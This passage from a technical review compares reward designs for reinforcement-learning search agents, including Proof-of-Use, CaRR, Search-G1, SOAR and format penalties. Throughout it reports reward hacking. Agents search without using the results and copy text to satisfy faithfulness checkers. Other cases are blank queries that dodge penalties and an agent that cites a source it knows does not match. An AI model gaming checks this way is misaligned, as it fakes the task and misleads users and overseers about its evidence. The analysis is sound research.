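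PiCA averaged 39.6% exact match at 3 billion parameters and 42.6% at 7 billion over three runs, while TIPS had 33.6% and 41.7%. The paper gives the improvement for the larger model as 4.4% in one place and 2.2% in another, and the scores match the lower figure. The extra work of training a judge isn't clearly worthwhile on other models. PiCA reached 45.0% with Qwen3-4B and 40.2% with Llama 3.1 8B, while Xie and colleagues reported 48.4% and 40.3% for TIPS. MuSiQue is also one of the seven test sets, which may have helped PiCA a little there, although the search agent itself trained on other questions.

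According to Wang and colleagues' comparison with ECA, contribution-weighted GRPO has a language model judge rate how much each round of searching contributed, then uses the ratings to redistribute the rollout's ordinary advantage among the rounds. A useless third search in a successful rollout can then get less credit than the two searches that found the answer. But if all the rollouts fail, the ordinary advantages are zero and there is nothing to redistribute. Veri-R1's validity weight has a similar limit, because it can only reduce credit already given for a correct label. PiCA, TIPS, IGPO and ECA can all still give good and bad searches different credit when every answer is wrong.

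### Where the gains appeared

The published scores allow a rough comparison by question difficulty. Most questions in three of the seven datasets (NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA) need a single fact, while questions in the other four (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle) need several. The table gives the average change in points when retrieval credit is added to an answer reward. IGPO's figures use F1 and the others use exact match.

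| Retrieval credit | Model | Algorithm | Single-fact questions | Multi-fact questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for wrong answers | 3B | PPO | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Bonus for wrong answers | 3B | GRPO | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Bonus for wrong answers | 7B | PPO | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| Bonus for wrong answers | 7B | GRPO | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| TIPS | 3B | PPO | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| TIPS | 7B | PPO | +1.0 | +7.0 |
| IGPO | 3B | GRPO | +12.9 | +19.4 |
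| IGPO | 7B | GRPO | +4.6 | +11.0 |
| ECA | 3B | GRPO | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| ECA | 7B | GRPO | +5.2 | +4.5 |

TIPS and IGPO helped most with questions that need several facts. This is expected, because a single answer reward gives little guidance about three or four dependent searches, and credit for each search adds that guidance. With ECA, however, nearly all of the gain at 3 billion parameters came from single-fact questions. Retrieval credit also has a limited effect on very hard questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, TIPS raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 1.2% with PPO to only 4.1%, and GRPO reached 3.6% without any retrieval credit.

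Model size is a poor predictor of how much rewarding good retrieval helps. IGPO helped the smaller model about twice as much as the larger one, ECA helped the larger model more, and TIPS improved both by about 12% relative to their baselines. A better, though still rough, predictor is how well the model had trained on answers alone. IGPO's biggest gain was on a small model that had scored only 32.3 without it. TIPS gave Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned little from plain PPO, a relative gain of 34%, but gave the much stronger Qwen3-4B only 7%. Jin and colleagues added their bonus to agents that were already training well with a format reward, so there was less to gain.

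This makes it important to try simpler fixes first. The 7-billion-parameter base model that Jin and colleagues trained with PPO and a format reward averaged 43.4%. On the same datasets and the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, instruction-tuned models of that size reached 41.7% with TIPS and 42.6% with either ECA or PiCA. The starting models and training lengths differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but it shows that choosing a good baseline can help as much as adding retrieval credit.

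In principle, the best argument for retrieval credit is that it can provide a training signal when every rollout in a group fails. This was common in ECA's training of the 3-billion-parameter model, where 3,285 of 8,192 groups (40%) contained no correct answer. GRPO provides no training signal for those groups, while ECA distinguished between searches in 97.8% of them. But the version of ECA that credited only the query did so in 98.0% of its failed groups and still ended up worse than GRPO. A signal on failed questions is useful only if it reinforces the right behaviour, and none of these experiments measured how much of the final gain came from questions that the agent had at first always failed.

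All of these methods were tested on questions with free-text answers. A likelihood-based reward would probably work less well for verifying claims. Evidence can greatly raise the log-likelihood of a name that the model would almost never have guessed, but if the model initially gives each of the three labels an equal chance, evidence can raise the log-likelihood of the right one by at most 1.1. If the claim's wording already leads the model to favour the right label, evidence can add even less.

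## How can a reward check that evidence was used?

Veri-R1's reward compares the agent's citations with a list of gold evidence, but most questions have no such list. An agent can also cite the right passage and still answer from memory. Some researchers have a language model judge the evidence when there is no gold list. Others change or delete the evidence and check whether the agent's output changes.

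### Tool-call hacking during training

Ma and colleagues describe two symptoms of tool-call hacking, in which an agent searches but does not depend on the results. The agent may rely on one tool or one fixed pattern of calls, or its reasoning and answer may stay the same when the meaning of the returned text changes.

The first symptom is easy to track. If pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i, and there are K tools, the normalised entropy of tool use is

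entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

One measure of how evenly an agent uses its tools is 1 when the agent uses all of them equally and 0 when it uses only one. Ma and colleagues found that this measure fell steadily during the training of DeepResearcher, whose reward covers only format and correct answers. For their own agent, it varied a lot early in training, then settled at an intermediate value.

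A version of DeepResearcher retrained with a third tool sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. If the remaining calls went to the third tool, the entropy of its tool calls was about 0.22.

Falling entropy is weak evidence of hacking, because an agent that uses one good search tool and reads every result carefully has an entropy of 0, while an agent that rotates through all its tools and ignores the results has an entropy of 1. The second symptom is much closer to the definition, but testing for it requires changing the evidence.

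### The Proof-of-Use reward

Proof-of-Use, a method from Ma and colleagues, gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each tool call, before reasoning further, the agent must state whether the results were helpful ("yes" or "no") and cite the helpful ones. The reward is the average of three parts, or −1 if the rollout breaks the basic format.

The first part is a citation check. A step scores +1 if its tags are valid, every cited identifier exists, and the verdict fits the number of citations (at least one for "yes", none for "no"). Otherwise it scores −1. The software averages these scores over the steps, and an agent that answers without calling any tool gets 0. The check tests only form, so an agent that always writes "yes" and cites the first passage scores +1 every time.

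The second part is the swap test. The software picks one step that passed the citation check. If the agent wrote "yes", the software replaces the text of the cited passages with text on an unrelated topic and measures how likely the model is to write "yes" after the change. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the test gives a reward of 0.7. If the agent wrote "no", the software replaces one of the passages with an invented one that looks relevant, and the reward is the increase in the probability of "yes". The reward is 0 if the verdict doesn't depend on the text. The test takes little compute because the model only processes the text again up to the verdict, without finishing the rollout.

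For the third part, a judge (a language model that grades another model's output) gives the answer two scores between 0 and 1. The support score measures how well the cited evidence backs the answer, and the correctness score measures how well the answer matches the reference.

answer score = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(τ − c)))

Here c is a running average of how correct the agent's recent answers were, τ is the value of c at which support and correctness count equally, and κ sets how sharply the weight shifts. With invented values of τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, α is 0.95 when c is 0.2 and 0.12 when c is 0.7. The agent therefore learns mostly from support early in training, when correct answers are rare.

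The next table shows the total reward late in training, when α is 0.12, assuming the swap test gives 0.7 when the verdict depends on the text and 0 when there was no search to test.

| Answer | Search and citations | Does the verdict depend on the text? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Valid, and they support the answer | Yes | 0.90 |
| Right | Valid, and they support the answer | No | 0.67 |
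| Wrong | Valid, and they support the answer | Yes | 0.61 |
| Right | No search | – | 0.29 |

Only the swap test separates the first two rows, so it is the only part of the reward that could penalise tool-call hacking by an agent with good citations. In the last two rows, a wrong answer with well-handled evidence gets twice the reward of a right answer from memory, which pushes the agent to search even for facts it reliably knows.

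### Does a changed verdict prove use?

The swap reward doesn't show that an agent used the evidence, because it checks only the agent's "yes" or "no" verdict on whether a passage is helpful. Suppose an agent remembers that Hellin was born in Oslet. It can rate passage b as helpful, rate it as unhelpful after the software replaces it with a passage about football, and still earn the full reward while answering from memory both times. The verdicts show that the agent can tell relevant text from irrelevant text, which it must be able to do to use evidence but can also do without using it.

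Replacing a passage with unrelated text also makes the test easy, because an agent could pass by checking whether the passage shares words with its query. A harder test would keep the passage about Hellin, change only the birthplace, let the agent finish, and check whether its label changes from SUPPORT to REFUTE. That would take much more compute, because the model would have to generate the rest of the rollout again.

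Ma and colleagues tried one intervention on the reasoning itself, replacing everything a tool returned with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check, while the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues describe this contrast as consistent across questions but give no rates. The comparison also favours their agent, which was trained to give this kind of verdict.

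### What Proof-of-Use achieved

With a 7-billion-parameter model, Proof-of-Use averaged 67.4 on seven question-answering datasets when a judge scored the answers, compared with 60.2 for DeepResearcher with the same tools. The gap in F1 was smaller, 57.2 against 52.6. Proof-of-Use was trained on a judge's correctness score, so some of the larger gain in judge scores may come from writing answers in a form that judges accept.

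Proof-of-Use also lost less accuracy than DeepResearcher when Ma and colleagues added a tool that was irrelevant to the task. On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, accuracy fell from 45.6 to 43.9 for Proof-of-Use and from 38.9 to 31.8 for DeepResearcher.

The two agents differed in more than their rewards. Proof-of-Use started from a model fine-tuned on GPT-5 rollouts, while DeepResearcher trained from scratch. The fine-tuned model averaged only 41.9 before reinforcement learning, so imitation alone doesn't explain the result, but it may have given the later training a better start.

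The ablations are training curves, and they compare these changes with the standard setup:

- **No support score.** Training became very unstable and often collapsed in its later stages.
- **A fixed average of support and correctness.** The agent learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower score.
- **Two swap tests per rollout instead of one.** Training was more stable and ended at a higher score.

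The collapse shows that the support score steadies training, but not that it makes the agent use evidence. The result for two swap tests is the best sign that the swap test has an effect. The natural comparison is a run with no swap test. The ablation figure includes one, but the discussion doesn't cover its result.

### Checking completeness without a gold list

Proof-of-Use asks whether the answer has support, but an answer can have support and still skip most of the question. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, address this with citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR). A rubric here is a checklist of facts, which a language model writes from the question itself. The method works like this:

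1. Before training, the model splits the question into statements of one fact each, with blanks for the unknown names. The perfume question becomes "E1 is the singer behind the perfume Curious" and "E1 was born in E0", where E0 is the answer.
2. After a rollout, a judge looks for those names in the agent's final response. A statement counts only if the response fills all its blanks.
3. The judge checks whether the cited web pages support each completed statement, using only the text that the agent retrieved from them. The software reads at most 20 cited addresses, so that an agent can't gain by citing everything.
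4. The software checks that each supported statement connects to the final answer through names it shares with other supported statements.

The rubric score is the share of statements that pass. If an agent gives evidence that the singer is Britney Spears but then answers "Houston" without evidence, the statement about the singer earns nothing because it has no supported link to the answer.

Zhang and colleagues combine the score with an outcome reward of 1 or 0:

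reward = outcome × (0.7 + 0.3 × rubric score / best rubric score in the group)

This reward is gated, since a wrong answer gets 0 regardless of its evidence. Suppose two correct rollouts satisfy eight and two of ten statements, and eight is the best score in the group. The first earns 1 and the second earns 0.775. Because each score is divided by the group's best, a correct rollout that satisfies only one statement in ten still earns 1 if no other rollout did better.

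The gate is milder than Veri-R1's validity weight, which can remove all the credit for a correct label, whereas the gate leaves 0.7 for a correct answer with no evidence. That is reasonable for questions with free-text answers, where guesses rarely succeed, but it would still make guessing worthwhile on claims with three labels.

### What CaRR changed

One training question asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. Its clues start with a charity that raises money for three health organisations and lead to the road through a hospital, a city, a bus depot and a highway. An agent trained only on correct answers worked from the last few clues and, after 21 rounds, correctly answered the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. It never established which city was meant and guessed Ottawa in its reasoning. The agent trained with CaRR took 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston, and cited a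 source for nearly every link. An outcome reward would score the two rollouts equally.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They limited each rollout to 64,000 tokens (word pieces) during training, then tested the agents with limits of 64,000 and 128,000. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of hard search questions.

| Model and limit | Before reinforcement learning | Answer reward only | With CaRR |
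|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 64,000 | 22.8 | 27.8 | 32.8 |
| 4B, 128,000 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 36.6 |
| 30B, 64,000 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
| 30B, 128,000 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 |

With the longer limit, training on answers alone left both models slightly worse than before. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. Under the answer reward, the number of tool calls kept falling, which works for short rollouts but means the agent gains little from a longer limit. With CaRR, the number fell at first and then kept rising.

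The ablations used the 4-billion-parameter model and the longer limit:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full CaRR | 36.6 |
| No check that the response names every unknown | 34.3 |
| No check that the evidence connects to the answer | 31.9 |
| Rubric weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3 | 32.4 |
| Rubric weight of 0.1 | 30.8 |
| Answer reward only | 28.7 |
| Rubric credit for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

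Without the connection check, agents learned to satisfy statements with names unrelated to the answer. In the last row, rewarding wrong answers for their evidence turned an eight-point gain into a small loss, because in groups with few correct rollouts the training reinforced some wrong ones. This agrees with the earlier result of Jin and colleagues, whose bonus for wrong answers lowered accuracy. It is harder to reconcile with Proof-of-Use, which also gives wrong answers a lot of credit and became unstable when part of that credit was missing. Proof-of-Use trained on easier questions, which may explain the difference, since wrong rollouts would more often have been scored against correct ones.

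Even with CaRR, the agent's evidence was far from complete. On questions that all three versions of the 30-billion-parameter agent had solved, the checklist had about ten statements. On average, the agent satisfied 4.5 of them before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training on answers alone and 5.2 after training with CaRR.

The judge is a possible weak point. When Zhang and colleagues checked it by hand, its verdicts were correct for 97.7% of names and 95.1% of statements. But the ten rollouts they checked came from a model that had not yet been trained against the judge, and reinforcement learning favours whatever the judge wrongly accepts. One of their success stories shows what such an error might look like. The question described a spy who blew their cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The CaRR agent found a source saying instead that an old acquaintance had recognised the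 spy. The agent noted the mismatch in its reasoning, then wrote "but we can cite that". Its final answer was correct, and Zhang and colleagues present the question as fully solved.

CaRR also can't detect an agent that answers from memory and looks for sources afterwards. This may not matter much to someone who wants to check the answer, since the sources still have to support it. It matters more if the agent is supposed to change its answer when the sources contradict its memory.

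### Rewarding reasoning that follows the evidence

Another approach scores the reasoning between the search and the answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) check whether the agent's reasoning makes proper use of the passages it has just read (information-think faithfulness) and whether its answer follows from its last piece of reasoning (think-answer faithfulness).

The researchers built on Search-R1 and trained with PPO. A judge model was too slow to run during training, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate its labels. The smaller model scores information-think faithfulness, and a text match checks whether the answer appears in the reasoning before it. The table gives averages over seven datasets.

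| Reward | Exact match | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| With a format reward | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| With information-think | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| With think-answer | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| With both | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

The second row is the agent that Jin and colleagues trained with a format reward. It was slightly more accurate than plain Search-R1, but its reasoning was much less related to both the passages and the answer. It often wrote its next query without discussing the passages it had just read, and kept searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer. The model must still have taken something from the passages to answer as well as it did, so a low score may mean only that the agent used the evidence without writing about it. A high score shows that the written reasoning matches the passages,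 but not that the answer came from them.

Adding the information-think reward improved both accuracy and faithfulness. The accuracy gain of 1.6 points is small for what may be a single run. The faithfulness gain is larger, but the same model supplied the reward and measured faithfulness. The think-answer reward added almost nothing, since the think-answer score rose just as much without it.

The faithfulness rewards worked only at small weights. An exact match earned 1, while the two faithfulness rewards added at most 0.05 and 0.02. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell if either weight went above 0.05. Accuracy also fell slightly if the rewards applied from the start of training, which they describe as a form of reward hacking, so they introduced them only after the first pass through the training data.

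### Predicting what would happen without the evidence

A more direct way to test whether the agent used the evidence is to delete the retrieved passages just before it answers and let it answer again. Running the model again for every rollout takes a lot of compute, so *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this only for a sample of questions and uses the results to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the model's hidden state, the internal numbers it has computed at that point, and estimates d, how likely the answer is to change without the passages. A second classifier estimates b, the chance that the model can answer without searching.

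A correct answer then earns

- 1 + λ × d × (1 − b) − η if the agent searched more than once
- the same without η if it searched once
- 1 + α × b if it didn't search

where λ, η and α are fixed weights, and α is unrelated to the one in Proof-of-Use. Wrong answers always earn less than correct ones. Suppose λ and α are both 0.5, the agent searches once, and d is 0.9. If the model probably doesn't know the answer (b = 0.2), searching earns 1.36 and answering directly earns 1.10. If it probably does (b = 0.9), searching earns about 1.05 and answering directly earns 1.45. Proof-of-Use would favour the search in both cases.

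To measure how much agents relied on evidence, Cheng and colleagues replaced the fact that contained the answer and counted how often an agent kept its original answer. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter Search-G1 agent kept its original answer in 3.4% of cases. It also made fewer searches per question than their version of Search-R1 (2.1 versus 3.3) and had a higher exact-match score (0.453 versus 0.352).

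The more interesting figure may be the one for Search-R1, which kept its answer in only 4.9% of cases. When that agent had searched and answered correctly, it nearly always depended on the passage, although its reward never checked for this. The untrained model could answer only 14% of these questions from memory, so it had little else to rely on. Tool-call hacking is therefore probably a bigger problem where the model already knows many of the answers, or where there are few labels to choose from. (An agent that follows a false replacement fact is also easy to mislead, so a low figure is not good in every respect.)

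The classifiers go out of date as the agent changes. Cheng and colleagues found that after 150 training updates, a classifier for evidence reliance that they had never refitted had an AUC of about 0.6 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while refitted versions scored 0.88 to 0.89. So every 25 updates, they repeat the deletions and refit both classifiers.

Deleting a passage can fail to reveal that the agent used it, because the agent's earlier reasoning stays in place. If that reasoning already contains "McComb", the agent can still answer "McComb" without the passage. When Cheng and colleagues also deleted the reasoning, or changed how the model generated its new answer, the results agreed with the standard test in 93–96% of cases, so this problem rarely mattered in their data. An answer can also change just because a transcript with missing passages is unusual input for the model.

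In a human audit of 600 questions, Search-G1 gave a correct and properly supported answer to 36.0%. An agent whose reward came from GPT-5 judging the evidence did so for 35.5%, which is no real difference. The advantage of the classifiers is that they avoid the need to run a large judge during training.

### Separating memory from retrieval

*SOAR* makes the agent declare whether it relied on retrieved passages or the model's memory, and gives extra reward if its answer matches the text from that source. For every query, the software retrieves passages as usual and also asks the model what it remembers. The second request contains only the query, so the earlier reasoning can't influence the reply. The agent sees both texts, labeled by source, before declaring which one it relied on.

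SOAR aims to stop the agent from inventing evidence when a search falls short. With a 3-billion-parameter model, a judge found fabricated evidence in 16.08% of Search-R1's rollouts and 4.05% of SOAR's. Most of the drop came from the new layout, which separates the sources and cut the rate to 6.75% even without the extra reward. Among correct answers, the layout cut the rate from 7.57% to 2.75%, and adding the reward cut it to 1.34%. Average exact match rose from 0.372 to 0.414.

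Part of the fall may come from relabelling. The judge decided whether the reasoning depended on facts in the information given to the agent. If that information included the remembered text, a claim that would count as fabricated in Search-R1 would count as grounded in SOAR, even if the model remembered it wrongly.

A second experiment provides some evidence that SOAR relies less on memory. In 5% of the training examples, misleading text replaced the correct evidence. These examples used questions that the model could answer from memory, so that training would favour ignoring the search results. Search-R1's fabrication rate rose by 2.15 percentage points and SOAR's by 0.33.

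The default check looks for the answer's exact text in the retrieved passage. This is convenient for names and dates, but it doesn't work for verifying claims, where the answer is a label such as SUPPORT. A passage about Marta Hellin can support a claim about her without containing that word, so checking whether the passage justifies the label would need a judge.

### When the agent learns to satisfy the checker

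Each of these checks is itself open to reward hacking. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows how far this can go. It trained models to write longer answers from retrieved text and rewarded them for being faithful to it. These are the results for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Faithfulness reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
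| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO, held near the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum by making the answers short and mostly copied. A copied sentence is always faithful to its source, whether or not it answers the question. The penalty stopped the copying, but the model then refused to answer about two thirds of the time. A Llama model reached a reward of 99.8 with little copying and no refusals, but its answers shrank to under eight words and its exact-match score was 0.5. *Copying Is Not Grounding* reduced both copying and refusals by giving credit only for sentences that the model wrote itself.

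Learned judges can also reward the wrong feature of citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) trained a simple preference model on the outputs of one model family and tested it on another. The preference model preferred outputs from the version with further training over those from the base version in 87% of pairs. When the number of citations was held fixed, it had no preference in 856 of 904 pairs. It almost entirely preferred more citations, regardless of how plausible they looked.

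Some checkers give an agent no signal to exploit or learn from. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used four models that check claims against evidence as rewards for a medical search agent. Whether a checker could train the agent depended on the spread of scores it gave during training, not on its accuracy on test data. This is expected with GRPO, which learns nothing from identical scores.

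Proof-of-Use looks more exposed to copying than the other designs above. On the perfume question, an agent could answer "Britney Spears" and cite the passage that names her, which might earn a high support score for a wrong answer. The defence is that the weight moves from support to correctness as the agent improves, but it also moves back if correctness falls. With the invented values used earlier, if copying lowered average correctness from 0.7 to 0.3, α would rise from 0.12 to 0.88, which would reward copying even more. Ma and colleagues report no such feedback loop, and in their experiments the shifting weight did better than a fixed one.

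An agent can earn SOAR's match reward by copying, since a wrong name taken from a retrieved passage still matches its declared source. The main safeguard is that most of the fall in fabrication came from the layout, which doesn't depend on the reward. An agent trained with *Beyond Correctness* could raise its score by restating each passage in its reasoning. This would add at most 0.05, compared with 1 for a right answer, so the incentive is weak as long as the agent can find right answers.

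CaRR and Search-G1 are better protected because neither adds a reward for evidence when the answer is wrong. The Qwen model's copied fragments and refusals would mostly have received no reward under either. Correct rollouts can still be misranked against each other, because CaRR's judge may be too lenient and Search-G1's classifiers may be out of date. The protection also depends on wrong answers being easy to catch. In claim verification, a guess is marked correct a third of the time, so the evidence check would have to catch many more guessed answers.

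## Which penalties keep an agent searching and answering?

A reward can be based on evidence only if the agent searches and then answers, and training can make it stop doing either. Researchers have mostly responded by adding small penalties and bonuses tied to searching and answering. These take little compute and need no gold evidence, but a penalty that corrects one fault can cause the opposite fault.

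### When the agent stops answering

Xu and colleagues compared exact match with F1 as training rewards and investigated why the F1 agents did worse. During training, the score sometimes dropped sharply, along with the share of rollouts that contained an answer. Accuracy on the questions the agents did answer stayed about the same, so they could still find answers but gave them less often.

They call this answer avoidance, and explain that a missing answer and a wrong one both earn 0, so the agent risks nothing by leaving the answer out. That can't be the whole explanation, because exact match also gives 0 to both, and F1 should favour answering because it gives partial credit. Leaving the answer out never earns more than answering under either reward, so answer avoidance looks more like a training failure than a way to earn more reward.

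An agent trained with an exact-match reward and a different prompt ended up doing something similar. Asked when the first Curious George book came out, it found a passage giving 1941 but kept writing that year in its reasoning instead of submitting it, even after the software reminded it how to submit.

### Charging for a missing step

The fix that Xu and colleagues tried, called F1+, subtracts 0.1 from the F1 reward if the agent made no search and another 0.1 if it gave no answer. On the perfume question, the rewards are:

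| Rollout | F1 | F1+ |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and answers "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the same answer from memory | 1 | 0.9 |
| Searches and answers "Houston" | 0 | 0 |
| Searches and gives no answer | 0 | −0.1 |
| Does neither | 0 | −0.2 |

With F1+, answer avoidance disappeared and training became stable. The next table gives average scores on seven question-answering datasets.

| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
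|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

F1+ clearly beat plain F1. Its lead over exact-match training is less certain, especially at 7 billion parameters, where the 0.007 difference could be chance. Xu and colleagues also didn't add the penalties to the exact-match reward, so the lead could come from the penalties alone.

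The two penalties were tested only together. The fault observed beforehand was missing answers, so the answer penalty probably produced most of the effect. The search penalty may have contributed little, and it has the drawback of lowering the reward for a correct answer from memory even when the model reliably knows the fact.

An agent can satisfy both penalties without doing anything useful. The search penalty depends only on whether the number of searches is zero, so one search with a blank query avoids it. Writing "unknown" as the answer avoids the other. (An agent with a good reason to withhold its answer would still pay the answer penalty if it wrote nothing.)

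In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found blank, punctuation-only and repeated queries in agents trained with only an exact-match reward. With a 3-billion-parameter model, 23.4% of rollouts had one of these faults, included a malformed search, or made no search at all. Those rollouts gave the right answer 19.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the rest, although hard questions may cause both the faults and the wrong answers. These agents had no search penalty to avoid, whereas a flat penalty would give an agent a reason to make such searches.

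Wang and colleagues reduced faulty rollouts to 7.0% by training the agent in two stages. The first stage rewarded it only for searches that returned the answer, and the second only for answering correctly. In the first stage, this simple reward generally worked better than one that also penalized faults such as repeated queries.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) uses a stricter rule than a flat penalty. The agent records facts as it searches, and its final reward is zero if it answers before recording any, so a blank search is not enough. Like Veri-R1's validity weight, this rule cancels the credit for a correct answer, but a single recorded fact can satisfy it, even if the question needs more.

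### Reasoning tags that pile up

Xu and colleagues found that the prompt can also cause collapse. They used PPO with an exact-match reward to train one agent with Search-R1's prompt, which requires tagged reasoning, and another with a shorter prompt that asks only for searches and an answer.

With the original prompt, the agent eventually added more and more reasoning tags, many of them empty or repetitive. In one rollout from before the collapse, it wrote three fragments about the Jacksonville Jaguars, including a wrong guess of 2007, before searching for the year of their last playoff appearance. It then found the right year, 2017, added an empty block of reasoning, and answered correctly. Later in training, some rollouts, like the Curious George one, had reasoning tags but no answer.

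The reward has no term for reasoning tags. But shortly before the collapse, rollouts with more tags tended to earn higher rewards, with a correlation of 0.431, compared with −0.047 in stable training. Xu and colleagues suggest that PPO credited the tags for success that came from something else, so the agent produced more of them. The correlation is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because a third factor, such as the type of question, could have affected both the tags and the reward.

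The shorter prompt prevented the pile-up and raised average exact match from 0.403 to 0.422 at 7 billion parameters and from 0.289 to 0.297 at 3 billion. It also removes most of the written reasoning that a reward like the one in *Beyond Correctness* scores.

### The choice of training algorithm

A penalty's effect can depend on the training algorithm. Xu and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO with REINFORCE, a much older method that reinforces each rollout in proportion to its reward. All three used the shorter prompt and the exact-match reward.

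The accuracy figures below are plain averages, calculated from the individual scores on the seven datasets. The published overall averages for the larger model (0.437 for REINFORCE, 0.433 for GRPO and 0.422 for PPO) aren't comparable with each other, because PPO's is a plain average while the other two give equal weight to single-fact and multi-fact questions, which raises them.

| Algorithm | 7B accuracy | Searches, single-fact questions | Searches, multi-fact questions | 3B accuracy |
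|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.425 | 1.02 | 1.68 | 0.328 |
| PPO | 0.422 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 0.297 |
| GRPO | 0.422 | 1.03 | 1.84 | 0.320 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE produced about equally accurate agents that differed more in how often they searched. The PPO agent made about two searches whatever the question, while the GRPO and REINFORCE agents usually made one when a question needed a single fact and more when it needed several. The smaller model settled on exactly one search under every algorithm. GRPO was the least stable algorithm and often collapsed, while REINFORCE and PPO converged.

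Xu and colleagues attribute REINFORCE's stability to its lack of a baseline, since GRPO's group average can be noisy and PPO's reward predictor can be wrong. But they also describe REINFORCE as sampling five responses per question to estimate a baseline, as GRPO does. If that description is right, REINFORCE's stability must have another cause. Their best agents combined REINFORCE with the shorter prompt and F1+, and averaged 0.442 and 0.331.

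Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) also found, in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, that GRPO collapsed within 300 steps for base and instruction-tuned models of both sizes. They traced the collapse to the probability that the model assigns to its own correct rollouts, which training should raise. This probability stalled early, then fell while the reward was still rising, and after about 120 steps it fell so fast that training broke down.

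Part of the cause is that wrong rollouts often begin with a good search. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of them returned the same passages as a correct rollout's. When GRPO penalizes a wrong answer, it also penalizes the good search before it, which makes correct rollouts that share that search less likely too.

Deng and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective without changing the reward. The penalty applies when an update would make a search or answer less likely even though the rollout containing it scored at least the group average. A weak version delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a stronger one prevented it. With only an exact-match reward, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 0.480, compared with 0.350 for the best earlier plain GRPO result.

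The 3-billion-parameter base model needed one more change because it tended to search only once. Deng and colleagues weakened the protection for the final answer's words, so that training preserved searches more strongly than early answers. The average rose from 0.360 to 0.440. The change encouraged searching without adding a search bonus, which the agent could have collected by making pointless calls.

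GRPO's poor ranking may therefore be due more to its standard form than to comparing rollouts within a group. The same instability could have caused the sudden fall in Qwen's evidence coverage when He and colleagues trained Veri-R1 without the validity weight.

### Rewards for correct format

A format reward can also keep an agent searching, by teaching it to write valid queries. Jin and colleagues used a weight, λ, to set how much format counts:

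| Answer | Correct format | Broken format |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong | λ | 0 |

λ was 0.2 for models with 3 and 14 billion parameters and 0.4 for models with 7 billion. The next table shows average exact match without and with the format reward.

| Model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, base | 0.303 → 0.389 | 0.312 → 0.382 |
| 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.325 → 0.334 | 0.336 → 0.319 |
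| 7B, base | 0.431 → 0.434 | 0.350 → 0.420 |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.385 → 0.370 | 0.396 → 0.378 |
| 14B, base | 0.479 → 0.459 | 0.462 → 0.491 |
| 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.433 → 0.456 | 0.446 → 0.471 |

Adding a format reward lowered accuracy in four of the twelve comparisons, so Jin and colleagues' conclusion that it consistently improves performance is too strong. They also conclude that it particularly helps base models, and the large gains all went to base models that had done poorly without it. Results were mixed for instruction-tuned models, which already follow formatting instructions fairly well.

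The 3-billion-parameter base model improved most on questions that need several facts. With PPO, its score rose from 0.088 to 0.323 on Bamboogle but only from 0.406 to 0.428 on Natural Questions, where a single search is often enough. Bamboogle probably improved more because the agent learned to keep searching after its first query.

In tests on the 7-billion-parameter base model, a small weight λ had little effect. Larger values made training converge faster, but when λ was too large, final accuracy fell, which Jin and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the format. The values in the reward table could explain this. At λ = 0.4, a well-formatted wrong answer earns 40% as much as a perfect rollout, and above 0.5 it earns more than a right answer with a broken tag.

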